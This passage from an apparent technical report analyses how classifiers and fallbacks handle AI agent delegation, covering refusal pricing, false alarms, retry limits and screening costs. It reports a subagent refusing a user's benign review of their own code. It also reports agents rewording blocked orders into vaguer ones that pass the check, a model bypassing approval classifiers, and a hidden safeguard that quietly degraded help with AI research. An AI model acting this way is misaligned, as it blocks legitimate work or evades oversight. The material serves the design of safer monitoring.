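A blocked request may also cost the developer money. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company charges for requests its classifiers refuse before any output if the reason is biology, the development of advanced language models, or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says it measures few false positives in these categories and wants to make large-scale evasion attempts more expensive. Cybersecurity refusals are free if they come before any output. If a refusal comes mid-answer, the developer pays for the input and the text produced so far. The fallback model's answer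 costs extra, although Anthropic usually gives a credit for storing the conversation in that model's cache.

### When a subagent's request is refused

A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity described one such case on the company's developer forum, in *Agent subagent triggered false refusal for "vulnerability scanning"*. The user asked the main agent to start a subagent to check the user's own website code for bugs, edge cases and security issues. The subagent replied that its guidelines prohibited "vulnerability finding, scanning, or analysis on concrete targets" and ended its task.

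The user blamed an overly strict filter, but the reply reads more like the model's own refusal than a separate classifier's decision. The user's request mentioned security issues, and the post doesn't include the orchestrator's delegation message. The orchestrator may have turned a general code review into a vulnerability scan, or left out that the code belonged to the user. The case shows that a harmless delegated task can fail this way, but we can't estimate how often from a single anecdote.

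Anthropic's developer guide is better evidence that refusals of subagents are a practical problem. It warns that one turn can produce several refusals, "for example an agent plus its subagents", and advises developers to budget retries for each request. It also shows that the classifiers on Anthropic's API can refuse a subagent's request as well as the orchestrator's, which Anthropic's help pages leave unclear. The guide doesn't give refusal rates.

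A fallback set up for the orchestrator doesn't carry over to model calls made inside a tool, so each subagent needs its own. Anthropic also recommends counting refusals separately, because a refusal doesn't register as an error.

Making delegation easier to inspect can also cause refusals. Anthropic says common triggers for the reasoning-extraction classifier include prompts that ask for the model's reasoning word for word and tool inputs with a field called "reasoning" or "trace". A developer might add such a field to the delegation tool so that a guardrail can read why the orchestrator chose a task, or an orchestrator might ask a subagent to report its full reasoning. Either could cause a refusal that the developer pays for, with no recommended fallback model. Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation or a summary of actions, which a guardrail could also read.

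The MAS-Guard experiment is still the closest measurement of how false alarms affect whole jobs. Agents with the guardrail scored nearly as well on harmless tasks as they did without it. The guardrail checked tools and user input as well as messages between agents, so how much of the difference came from screening delegation messages is unknown.

### What can follow an alarm

A false alarm need not stop the job. MAS-Guard, for example, can allow a message with feedback or ask the user, as well as block it. The main choices compare as follows:

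| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|
| End the job | The user loses the job | Nothing further happens |
| Refuse and let the agent try another way | The agent loses one attempt | The agent may find a safe way, or reword the same order |
| Ask the user | The job waits | The user can stop it, if paying attention |
| Warn the agent | The job continues | The agent may ignore the warning |
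| Switch to a weaker model | The job continues, perhaps less well | The weaker model handles the request |

After a refusal, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent try another way in most cases. The agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without working around the block. According to Anthropic, a false positive then usually leads to a single retry. In the branch example, after a refused delegation, the orchestrator could ask a subagent to list the branches instead of deleting them.

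After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. If the program is running unattended, Claude Code ends the process instead. A harmless session would reach 20 refusals after an average of about 5,000 checked actions at a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, or about 235 at the first stage's rate of 8.5 percent.

The limit of three in a row is more likely to end a harmless job. If the classifier's errors were independent and occurred 0.4 percent of the time, the chance that it would wrongly refuse any three given actions would be about one in 16 million. But an agent that retries usually attempts something similar, so the classifier may well refuse again for the same reason. If each retry had an even chance of refusal, a quarter of first refusals would lead to three in a row. An unattended job could then fail because of a single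 misunderstanding.

Letting an overeager agent try again also gives it another chance to do the wrong thing. Anthropic reports that in its tests, the model behind Fable 5.1 could still sometimes bypass approvals and auto mode's classifiers. When an orchestrator delegates, the danger is that it replaces a clear order with a vague one that passes the check.

When Wu and colleagues reverse a blocked command, the agent's next attempt starts from a clean state. Refusing a delegation message requires no reversal because the subagent hasn't started. A false alarm at that point also wastes less work than one halfway through the task.

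Asking the user lets the person who knows what was meant decide, but it works only if questions are rare and usually worth asking. If 2 percent of alarms are correct, the user answers about 49 needless questions for each useful one. Claude Code users already approved nearly every permission request, and frequent needless questions would give them even less reason to read carefully.

A mistaken warning does almost no harm, so warnings suit uncertain signs, such as a suspicious passage in a web page. But an agent can ignore a warning, so a warning is a poor response to an order that would cause irreversible damage.

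Switching to a weaker model works only when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. If Fable 5.1 could help develop a weapon and Opus 5 could help much less, passing a doubtful biology question to Opus 5 reduces the risk while still giving a student an answer. In the branch example, switching wouldn't help, because a weaker model can delete 41 branches just as easily.

The switch can also last beyond the doubtful request. Anthropic's API keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over a conversation, and sends later requests that allow fallbacks straight to that model. This avoids paying for another refusal, but one false alarm can leave the rest of the conversation on a weaker model. Anthropic identifies a conversation by the text at its start, so a subagent with its own context should have a separate record, and its fallback shouldn't downgrade the orchestrator.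 If several subagents fall back at once, though, they can hit the weaker model's rate limit, and requests over the limit stay refused.

If users turn off automatic model switching in Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or pick another model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Switching back to Fable may trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* warns developers that refusals will continue unless they remove or rephrase the turn that caused the first one. Delegation makes repeated refusals easier to avoid, because an orchestrator can replace the subagent with one that has a clean context, as long as it doesn't copy the text that caused the refusal into the new task.

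Users also need to know that a switch has happened. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that reduced its help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and replaced it with a visible fallback, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives, because visible ones have to withstand people probing them. But a hidden false alarm in a subagent would be especially hard to notice, because the orchestrator might accept deliberately weakened work as the best the subagent could do.

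### Time, tokens and the cheap first stage

Anthropic describes auto mode's first stage as fast and cheap, but doesn't report the delay in seconds or the token count for either stage. Auto mode limits the delay by exempting edits inside the project and sending only flagged actions to the slower stage.

The delay also depends on where the checks are placed. Suppose each check takes two seconds, and an orchestrator starts three subagents at once, each of which makes four tool calls in sequence. The three delegation checks can run in parallel, adding two seconds in total, while checks on the tool calls add eight. If subagents start their own subagents, each further level adds another two seconds for delegation checks.

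A fallback can be slower than an ordinary check. If a classifier blocks a request before any output, the user waits for the blocked attempt and then for the weaker model to start responding.

To see when a cheap first stage pays, let *c*₁ be the cost of the first stage, *c*₂ the cost of the second and *f* the share of messages that the first stage flags. Every message goes through the first stage, and only flagged messages go through the second:

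- average cost with two stages = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Two-stage screening costs less than running the second stage on every message if *c*₁ is less than (1 − *f*) × *c*₂. When harmful messages are rare, *f* is about 8.5 percent at auto mode's rates, so adding the first stage saves money if it costs less than about 91 percent of what the second stage costs. If it costs a tenth as much as the second stage, the average cost falls by about 81 percent.

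But the first stage still has to read the whole transcript to produce its one-word answer, and reading can cost more than writing. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens, and $0.25 per million input tokens that it has already processed and stored in a cache. The table applies these prices to a hypothetical check that reads 50,000 tokens and, when it reasons, writes 500. The table leaves out the charge for storing text in the cache.

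| State of the transcript | Reasoning on every message | Two stages | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the classifier | $0.525 | $0.503 | 4% |
| Already in the cache | $0.038 | $0.016 | 58% |

Auto mode's classifier is a different model with its own prices, so only the pattern carries over. When the transcript is new, a cheap first stage saves time but little money, because most of the cost comes from reading the transcript and the second stage can reuse what the first has read. The first stage saves a lot of money when successive checks can reuse most of the transcript, as they could in a long session. A check that needs only the user's request and the delegation message would be cheap either way.

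The first stage also makes screening less accurate, because whatever it misses never gets a second look. Reasoning about every message could, at most, catch the 6.6 percent of overeager actions that auto mode's first stage missed, which would lower the overall miss rate from 17 to about 10 percent. That possible gain may not justify the delay across thousands of tool calls, but the extra reasoning adds very little delay when there are only three delegation messages.
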